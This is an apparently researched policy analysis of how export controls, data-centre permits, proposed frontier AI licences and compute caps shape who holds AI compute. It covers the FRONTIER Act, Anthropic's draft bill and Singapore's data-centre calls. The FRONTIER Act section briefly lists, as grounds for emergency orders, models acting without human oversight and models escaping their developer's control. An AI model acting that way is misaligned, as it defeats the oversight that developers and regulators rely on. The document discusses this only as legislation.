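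But few of the chips seem to have reached them. None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals therefore don't reliably show who gained capacity, only whom BIS was willing to let buy the chips.

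In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, argued that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would throw away a strategic advantage (The Straits Times, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). The decision to allow the sales reportedly rested partly on the progress of Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker. Moolenaar wrote that this progress came from a chip Huawei had obtained illegally through shell companies, and he expected its next chip, made entirely in China, to be worse. If he is right, the export controls were more effective than Huawei's products made them appear.

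### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad or smuggle them in. Renting appeared to be legal. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention renting, and BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover computing services. The licence requirement helped create a new group of chip owners in countries that did not need licences. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

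BIS responded in November 2026 by requiring licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. It also said that the 2023 rule had always covered some of this business, for example where a Chinese company was a data centre's main user. A data centre that already supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to get the licence it needs to continue. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this, because the agency had asked Congress for a new law on the subject.

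The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent. A Malaysian operator's supplier now has to apply for a licence, while the supplier of an American-owned data centre in Malaysia only has to send monthly reports. The limit on Chinese tenants applies to both data centres but not to those inside the United States, so some rental income could move from Southeast Asia to the United States. The rule took effect only on November 19, 2026, and no one has measured this effect yet.

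Smuggling gets chips to companies that no licensing official would approve. For example, investigators recently found Nvidia's restricted B300 chips in a data centre used by the state-owned operator China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Smuggling also rewards middlemen willing to break the law and hides the final owner.

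Enforcement has been slow. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist until November 2026. It maintains that it followed proper procedure.

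### The bills of 2026

Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from BIS. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders in both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. The act had not passed as of early December.

The original version of the AI Overwatch Act would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licences for China, so that it could pass a resolution to block them (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A later version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported chips, which would make smuggling harder. The Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

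A fourth proposal, the Gain AI Act, would have given American companies first claim on chips before any could go to China. Congress dropped it in 2025 after Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign against it. The January 2026 rule still includes a similar priority, requiring sellers to certify that American customers will not have to wait.

### What has changed so far

The best evidence that the export controls changed who holds capacity comes from offshore rental, but even there the size of the effect is uncertain. Southeast Asia has cheap land and growing demand of its own, so some of its new data centres would have opened without the controls.

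It is harder to show that export licences helped the largest American cloud companies. The five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose in 2024 and 2025, but they need no export licence for chips they install in the United States, and the Diffusion Rule's caps never applied. The exemptions for American companies in the UAE and Southeast Asia began in July and November 2026, so they cannot explain the earlier rise, though they now give those companies an advantage over local operators.

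Chinese chip makers have gained a partly protected market. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Eastland notes that it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. Nvidia and AMD argue that very broad restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Both companies have an obvious interest in making this prediction, but it is plausible because Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have more reason to tolerate the faults of local ones.

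Production is the main obstacle for Chinese chip makers. In July 2025 Moolenaar estimated that Huawei would make only 200,000 of its main AI chip that year, while American companies planned to deploy 14 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. His estimate assumed no growth from the year before, so it may be too low. Chinese companies have also been buying equipment to expand production. Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn* reports that a congressional inquiry found they bought $38 billion of advanced chipmaking equipment in one year, 66% more than in 2022. Much of it came from Japanese and Dutch firms, which could sell to customers that their American competitors could not. If the Match Act blocks those sales, Chinese chip makers could have too little equipment to supply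 their home market, even if they have much of it to themselves.

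## Permits for data centres where capacity is limited

A company with permission to buy advanced chips still needs a building and enough electricity to run them. Several governments have restricted new data centres because of the power, water and land they use. These restrictions help those who already have data centres, though the governments were not trying to decide who would hold AI compute.

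### Singapore's pause and its two calls

In 2019 Singapore's government told the data-centre industry that it was pausing growth. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), officials had approved 14 data centres with 768 megawatts of computing capacity on state-owned industrial land over five years, up from 12 with 307 megawatts in the previous five. The government stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped new projects on land it had already released.

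Companies with earlier approvals could still build during Singapore's pause, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. A company that had applied too late therefore could not build, even if its proposal was better.

In July 2022 the government reopened entry through a pilot competition, in which the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) chose among companies' proposals. *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot data centre* (EDB and IMDA, 2023) gives the results, and *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (EDB and IMDA, 2026) gives those of a second, larger call.

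| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Result | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Proposals received | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance; Equinix; GDS; Microsoft | Digital Realty; Equinix; Keppel Data Centres; ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |

Each winner of the second call provisionally received 50 megawatts. No single award is large by frontier standards, because the full 200 megawatts is only about what OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was using for its chips in December 2025.

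In both calls the agencies looked for energy efficiency, better international connections and a contribution to Singapore's economy. EDB and IMDA's *Launch of second Data Centre* (2025) sets out the criteria for the second call. Cooling and other equipment may use at most 25 units of electricity for every 100 that the computers use. At least half the power must come from approved green sources, such as biomethane or solar panels built into the walls. Applicants also had to state how much they would invest and propose activities such as research or training in Singapore.

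The listed criteria do not include a cash bid, so the winners keep whatever the right to build is worth beyond the cost of fulfilling their promises. Some of these promises, such as green energy and research partnerships, benefit the public, unlike money spent on lobbying.

The pilot admitted at least one newcomer. GDS's international business, since renamed DayOne, is using its award to build its first data centre in Singapore, a 20-megawatt site, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*. But all four winners of the second call already ran several data centres there, according to The Star's *Singapore allocates 200MW of new data centre capacity to four operators* (2026). Equinix won in both rounds and has received a quarter of the 280 megawatts awarded so far. Its first award was for 20 megawatts, The Straits Times' *Equinix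 to build 6th data centre in Singapore with 348M investment* (2024) reports. Two rounds are too few to show a trend, but the criteria suit companies with a record of running efficient data centres.

The second call also went entirely to colocation companies, whose main business is renting out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines. The pilot's winners included Microsoft and ByteDance, which are large users of computing themselves. When a colocation company holds the permit, its tenant owns the chips. This adds a landlord to the chain of owners, renters and users of compute, and the landlord may collect much of the scarcity value.

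The two calls released about 40 megawatts a year on average over the seven years after the pause began, compared with roughly 150 a year in the five-year period that had worried the government. EDB and IMDA will consider another call in 18 to 24 months, so a company that lost in August 2026 may not know until 2028 whether it can try again. A separate scheme is open to companies offering "transformative and outsized" benefits to Singapore. These are probably large companies.

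### Building moves to Johor

Much of the unmet demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Johor was Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data-centre market in 2024, and South China Morning Post's *Singapore spillover data centres benefits Malaysia’s Johor* links this growth to Singapore's moratorium. By the first half of 2026, Johor had 1,110 megawatts in operation and 602 under construction, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). Singapore had 1,118 megawatts, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026).

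Johor would have attracted some of this construction anyway, because it has more land and lower costs. But Singapore's limit shifted computing capacity to its neighbours more than it reduced the region's total. On Batam, a nearby Indonesian island, one company plans a 360-megawatt AI data centre, which is more capacity than Singapore has awarded in both calls combined.

Johor has since introduced its own restrictions. W.Media's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers* reports that, because of water use, the state now refuses the two lowest classes of data centre, which have the least backup equipment. New applications go through five stages of vetting. By November 2025 Johor had approved 51 projects, of which only 17 were operating. The other 34 may have the same advantage as the Singapore projects approved before 2019.

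Malaysia's federal policy favours AI data centres. In February 2026 the prime minister said that for the past one to two years the country had been limiting approvals for non-AI data centres. The US export rule of November 2026 is more lenient towards American-owned operators in Malaysia, so the same approved site in Johor may be worth more to an American company than to a local one.

### Ireland's grid connections

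In Ireland the permission that matters most is a connection to the electricity grid. Data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the CRU, the energy regulator. In 2021 the CRU told the grid operators to consider whether an applicant's location had spare capacity and whether the applicant could generate its own power or cut its use when supplies were short. In practice this nearly stopped new connections. Business Post's *New Dublin data centres barred from connecting to national grid* reported that EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, had told the industry to expect no new connections around Dublin until 2028 at the earliest.

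The CRU replaced this approach on December 12, 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) describes three sets of conditions, based on the most power a site may draw, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data centre, one MVA is roughly a megawatt.

| Maximum draw from the grid | Generation the developer must provide | Renewable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None | No requirement |
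| 1 to 10 MVA | New generators or storage able to cover the full draw, normally sharing the site's connection | 80% of annual use from new Irish projects within six years |
| 10 MVA or more | The same, but with a separate grid connection | The same |

Developers cannot avoid the conditions by splitting a large project into small applications. Nearly every colocation centre, and every site built for a large cloud company, falls into the top group.

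Anyone who meets the conditions of Ireland's grid connection policy can apply, so it can work as a standards licence in a region with spare capacity. In Dublin it can work as limited entry, because the grid operators must also check the location of each data centre. They will reject one if the local grid would need major reinforcement, according to Mondaq's *Ireland’s Data Centre Connections*, which describes capacity in Dublin as extremely tight.

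Applications made before the new policy remain under the earlier rules. The CRU had also exempted existing applications in 2023, when it told the operators to start considering the emissions of proposed data centres. A developer who applied early could avoid a requirement that a later rival had to meet, even if neither had started building.

Data centres with signed connection agreements can also grow without new ones. Data centres and other new technology users have contracts for about 2,100 MVA of capacity on the transmission grid, according to EirGrid figures quoted by Gript, an Irish news site. EirGrid forecasts that demand already under contract will raise data centres' electricity use by 55%, from 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 14.6 in 2034.

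Some developers are building without the grid. The Irish Times' *What the world can learn from Ireland’s battle to power data centres* (2026) reports that Pure Data Centres has launched a 110-megawatt private power system in Dublin and that five others are under construction there. This limits the value of a grid connection, since a developer will not pay a higher premium for a connected site than the extra cost of generating its own power. That cost can be high, particularly with renewable fuels such as biomethane. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) notes that the government also opposes off-grid data centres that run mainly on fossil fuels.

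The new policy is in force, but environmental groups are challenging it in court because they think it will lock in fossil-fuel use. The hearing is due in May 2027. Until then, new applicants proceed at their own risk.

### Local limits and national proposals in the United States

The United States has no national limit on building data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium, and a pending Senate bill would address the costs that data centres impose on the grid.

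The restrictions already in force are mostly local. Some counties and cities have refused to rezone land for data centres. More than 40 ballot measures in 2026 concerned data centres. Each takes effect only if voters approve it, and only in the area it covers.

Local limits have so far moved construction more than they have stopped it. Zoning disputes have made it harder to build in Loudoun and Prince William counties in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, according to *Global Data Center Trends 2026* (2026), a survey by the property company CBRE. Developers are increasingly looking south towards Richmond. Even so, Northern Virginia added 1,136 megawatts in the year to early 2026, slightly more than Singapore's total capacity.

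A developer refused in one county can try the next, but under a national moratorium it would have to build abroad, where its chips might need an export licence. Existing American sites would probably become far more valuable, and the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute would be well placed to benefit. They could also replace old chips with faster ones in the same buildings, unless the moratorium covered upgrades.

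A law on grid costs would affect owners differently. If the law made every large data centre pay for the grid upgrades it needed, the number of data centres could still grow. If it charged only new ones, existing owners would have a permanent cost advantage over later entrants.

### How early builders gain

When a government stops new building, existing owners' buildings and signed grid connections function as a licence. The government does not need to certify or list these owners, the way the United States did for approved chip buyers in the UAE. As demand grows, customers compete for the same space and offer higher rents.

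Suppose an owner leases out a 20-megawatt data centre, and the limit on new building adds $100 a month to the rent for each kilowatt. The extra income is $24 million a year (20,000 × $100 × 12). At a discount rate of 8%, that adds $300 million to the value of the site if investors expect the limit to be permanent, or $161 million if they expect it to end in ten years. Someone who later buys the site at a price that includes this increase is in Tullock's trap, because they earn only a normal return and would lose money if the limit ended sooner than expected.

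A tenant with a long lease may gain first, because it keeps paying its old, lower rent until the lease ends and the landlord can charge the new market rate. An AI company that owns its data centre receives no rent, but it has capacity that its rivals cannot easily add.

Old approvals can be valuable even if nothing has been built under them. Amsterdam has a moratorium on projects above 70 megawatts. CBRE reports that some operators, including Pure Data Centres, have won permission for new projects there by reusing proposals that officials had already approved. Fitch, a credit-rating agency, expects conditions around Singapore and Johor to favour companies with established customers and secure access to power, according to Business Today.

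For frontier compute, however, an old data centre may be a poor substitute for a new one. CBRE notes that many of Singapore's older facilities were not designed for AI, and that the available space is too scattered for a single large installation. The owners of older facilities may collect higher rents from ordinary customers without gaining any power over frontier AI.

### What rents and vacancies show

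Singapore's market has tightened since the pause. In late 2017, 91% of its data-centre space was occupied and rents were $282 to $326 per kilowatt per month, according to CommercialGuru's *S’pore retains status as Asia Pac’s biggest data centre market*. By early 2026, CBRE put vacancy at 2% and the average asking rent at $403, the highest of the four large Asia-Pacific markets it tracks. That is a rise of about a third if the 2017 rents are in US dollars, and more if they are in Singapore dollars. The property firm Knight Frank puts vacancy higher, at 4.9%.

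The pause cannot explain all of this, because American rents also rose without a national limit on building. They went from about $120 per kilowatt per month in 2021 to $195, according to WCBM's *Data center market coming off record year amid demand from AI, more*. Vacancy is 0.3% in Northern Virginia, lower than in Singapore, and 0.7% in Johor despite all the new construction. But Amsterdam has a moratorium and a vacancy rate of 9.4%. A limit on new building seems to matter much more when demand is strong and customers cannot easily go elsewhere.

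Lease renewals give better evidence about who receives the money. Keppel DC REIT, a listed property trust that owns data centres in ten countries, raised rents on renewed leases by 39% in 2024 and 45% in 2025 (Guha, 2026, *Riding The Hyper Scale Tailwinds; Growth Intact*). In the first quarter of 2026 the increase was 50%, mostly from Singapore, according to The Edge Singapore. Another trust, NTT DC REIT, renewed a Singapore lease at a 23% higher rent. These owners earned more from space they already had, but the renewals do not separate the effect of the pause from that of rising demand for AI.

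The increases also came late, because tenants whose leases had years to run were still paying older rents well after 2019. Anyone checking landlords' income soon after the pause would have missed much of the gain. Keppel DC REIT has now renewed most of its large colocation contracts and expects smaller increases in future.

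## Proposed licences for frontier AI developers

Since 2023, company executives, researchers and members of Congress have proposed extending licensing beyond chips and buildings to AI developers, or to each model they train. None of these proposals has become law in the United States.

### From a Senate hearing to a full approval scheme

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and have the power to revoke licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, treated licensing more cautiously, as one option among several. It proposed that governments begin with safety standards, and with registration and reporting so that officials would know what developers were doing. A regulator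 could then enforce the standards by punishing violations, or by licensing the release of the most capable models and perhaps their development too.

Licensing is much harder on a new developer than punishment for violations, because the developer has to wait for a decision, and pay its staff in the meantime, instead of starting work at once.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed licensing scheme based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Before a training run above a large compute threshold, the developer would apply for authorisation, describing the model, its expected capabilities and the safety and security measures in place. While the model trained under monitoring, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments.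 If the results satisfied the regulator, it would permit release under stated conditions.

This kind of approval covers a model rather than a company, so even an established developer would need a new approval for each major model. The regulator would not limit the number of approvals, which makes this a standards licence and means an approval would have no scarcity value.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a similar requirement in a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would have made developers submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release.

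President Trump chose a voluntary scheme instead. His executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved had pushed for a mandatory framework.

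The disclaimer limits what agencies can do under one section of the order, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing. It does not bind Congress or affect export licences for chips. Developers were still subject to official control. In the same month, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

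### What the FRONTIER Act would license

The main bill now before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require licences for the organisations that evaluate the largest developers, but not for developers themselves.

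The bill puts developers into three categories, and each has all the duties of the one above it in the table.

| Category | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, and register |
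| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

The revenue and spending of affiliates count too, so a large technology company could not avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both financial tests, so an independent laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have only the duties in the first row.

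A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and that their methods were good enough. The bill sets no limit on the number of evaluators. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

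Registration comes closest to a licence for developers. A large developer could not lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current statement and paying a fee, and the penalty would be $10,000 a day. But the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a developer that files accurate information and pays. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more and update the statement when that information changed materially. Officials would learn about many changes of control, but this part of the bill would not let them block any.

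The strongest power over developers is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of the model materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to be of a listed kind:

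- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. The power would cover frontier developers of every size.

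The FRONTIER Act would let a developer carry on until the Secretary issued an order, whereas under a licensing scheme a slow regulator holds up the developer. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. These rules would make entry easier, but a dangerous model might already be in use before anyone tried to stop it. A developer under an order would keep its chips and could use them for other models or rent them out.

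*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach a vote in December. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January, and Lau and colleagues find it unclear what form the Democrats' AI policy will take. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, which would be closer to the scheme in *Certified Safe*.

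### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, during a wider dispute over whether to slow frontier development, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but gives officials less power.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with the Commerce Department |
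| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to later court review | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Dangers that justify a halt | Several kinds of weapon, cyberattacks, serious crimes by unsupervised models, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Officials' power to write detailed rules | Extensive | Very limited |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would not let the government act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled fraud. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Bullock explaining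 that someone who cares about safety might still want weaker powers because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse strong ones. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February. Mowshowitz thinks the company put its business interests and political risk ahead of safety.

Both bills would override state laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists statutes in California, New York and Illinois that the FRONTIER Act would override. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports the technology industry's complaint that differing state rules are too costly to follow. If so, a single national rule would help small developers most, because they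 have less revenue to cover the cost of following several sets of rules.

### How a licence could protect incumbents

In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed this to both genuine safety concerns and business interests, since such reviews would favour large, well-funded companies. That suspicion rests on three premises: compliance costs about the same for developers of any size, experience makes approval faster, and regulators come to depend on the companies they license.

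Much of the cost of compliance is fixed because a developer needs secure systems, safety tests, lawyers and an audit whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Suppose full compliance costs $40 million a year, with $5 million for a safety framework and audit and $35 million for continuous outside evaluation. These amounts are invented, as no one has yet had to comply. Suppose also that one developer spends $20 billion a year on AI development and another spends $400 million. The FRONTIER Act would class the first as "very large" and the second as "large" if their revenues are high enough.

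| Developer's yearly spending | Share if both pay the full $40 million | Share if only very large developers need an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $400 million | 10% | 1.25% |

If both developers pay the full cost of compliance, it takes up 50 times as large a share of the smaller one's spending as of the larger one's. Exempting the smaller developer from outside evaluation reduces that ratio to about six.

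Delay can hurt a small developer more than fees do. For example, a developer with no income and $600 million, enough to last 18 months, would spend a third of its money during a six-month wait for approval. An established company also loses sales while it waits, but it can keep selling its earlier models.

The pseudonymous commentator amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, worries that a shortage of licensed evaluators could restrict competition in this way. The FRONTIER Act would require only very large developers to use evaluators, so a shortage would not affect a start-up, but it could affect a company catching up with the leaders. Once the evaluation system was running, a developer would have 90 days from becoming very large to hire an evaluator, and by then established rivals might have booked the best ones. The bill would require the Government Accountability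 Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on barriers to entry for evaluators.

A company on its tenth application knows which tests officials trust and can reuse much of its earlier paperwork. Early applicants might also influence the tests. In the *Certified Safe* scheme, developers propose the experiments, so officials could come to expect evidence that suits the early applicants' technology, even from a later applicant with a different one. Newcomers could partly make up for this by hiring experienced staff and copying published methods.

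Approval can also become more demanding over time, as it did in the history of US drug regulation that *Certified Safe* describes. In 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress first required evidence that a new drug was safe before it could go on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety. A company entering the industry after 1962 therefore faced a harder process than its older rivals had when they started. That could have helped the older companies, but the rule change alone does not show that they gained market share.

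The premise about regulators is usually called regulatory capture, an idea the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971. Officials need technical information and skilled staff, and in frontier AI the leading companies have most of both. Over the years, officials may come to see problems as those companies do. Evaluators would also have a financial reason to favour those companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, describes the companies developing the most advanced models as a "handful" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If there were six very large developers of similar size, an evaluator that offended one would lose a sixth of its market. But the evaluator would also have a reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence for missing a danger.

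The leading companies are trying to influence the rules. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. amuse cites newspaper reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support some of the FRONTIER Act's provisions. Such lobbying is weak evidence of capture, because a company that sincerely wanted safety rules would lobby for them too.

### How strong the barrier would be

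The FRONTIER Act's sponsors respond to the argument about incumbents by pointing to the bill's thresholds, which would spare small developers most of the cost. A start-up that trains only small models would have no duties under the bill. The thresholds would help a company less once it grew past them, although by then it could afford more. A developer that had just become very large would be spending about $3.3 billion a year, and the extra $35 million in the example would be about 1% of that.

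The cost of training also limits entry far more than any of these rules would. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024 and projected $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceX's chips. Another $40 million would make little difference to a newcomer that could raise that much.

This is a good reply for developers at the frontier but a weaker one for those a year or two behind. Better algorithms quickly reduce the cost of matching an older model, while the cost of compliance may not fall at all. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls roughly sixfold each year.

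### Why a compute threshold shifts

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $140 million. The table starts with a training run ten times that size and applies the sixfold yearly gain, keeping the price of computing constant.

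| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | Training cost | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | $233 million | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | $39 million | No |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | $6.5 million | No |

After two years, a developer could match the original model for about $39 million. Compliance costing $40 million a year would then be a serious obstacle, but the model would be below the threshold, so the developer might have no duties. This is good for competition, but the model would be just as capable as the one Congress wanted to regulate. To keep covering models that capable, the threshold would have to fall sixfold every year.

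However, cheaper chips and larger budgets bring more training runs above any fixed threshold. When *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, no known model had passed the US government's reporting threshold, which was also 10²⁶ operations, but the amount of computing used for training had been growing more than fourfold a year.

Efficiency seems to have mattered more at Anthropic. The company disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total. If Anthropic's figures also include them, the Secretary of Commerce could not normally use an emergency order against most of its 2026 models. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if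 it had trained even one model above the threshold.

A fixed threshold can even favour incumbents. Suppose an established developer has secret methods that let it train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while a newcomer needs three times as many, 1.8 × 10²⁶, to match it. Only the newcomer's model would count as a frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This would prevent a captured regulator from lowering them to burden newcomers. But if officials were worried about efficient models below the thresholds, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

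Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that coverage should depend on characteristics of the developer, such as its spending on AI research, rather than on the compute used to train each model. A large company would then remain covered however little compute its training required. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach only in part, because its spending tests apply only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. Even a test based on spending alone would miss a small company that reproduced a dangerous model for $6.5 million.

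The White House order avoids this gap by having the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, based on their cyber capabilities. A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts, but it may not know how capable a model will be until it has paid for the training. If the order's framework became mandatory, a newcomer could spend most of its money on a model before learning that it needed permission to release it.

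## Proposed caps on compute and tradable compute permits

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer that met its requirements use as much compute as it could pay for, but other proposals would limit the amount. Some of them come from a debate about "pacing the frontier", which means controlling how fast the most capable AI improves.

Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) distinguishes three ways to pace AI development. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into improving AI. Safety gates hold up development until a model meets a standard. Speed limits restrict how much progress is allowed at a time. Leicht would use all three in sequence. Input limits most directly affect who can use frontier compute, and two of the proposed versions copy government-created markets for pollution permits.

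### Tradable permits for training

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes permits for training compute in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in each period. Developers would need permits for the compute they used, and could trade them. The number of permits a run required would also depend on a risk multiplier, based on independent evaluations, which would be lower for developers with stronger safeguards. In its simplest form:

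permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

If a permit costs $1 million and covers one unit of compute at a multiplier of 1, a developer using 100 units would pay $80 million at a multiplier of 0.8 and $150 million at 1.5. Christoph wants developers to save money this way by doing safety work, but large developers would save more. At that price, lowering the multiplier from 1 to 0.8 would save $200 million on a 1,000-unit run and only $20 million on a 100-unit run. If the necessary safety work costs $50 million regardless of the run's size, only the larger developer would save money overall by doing it.

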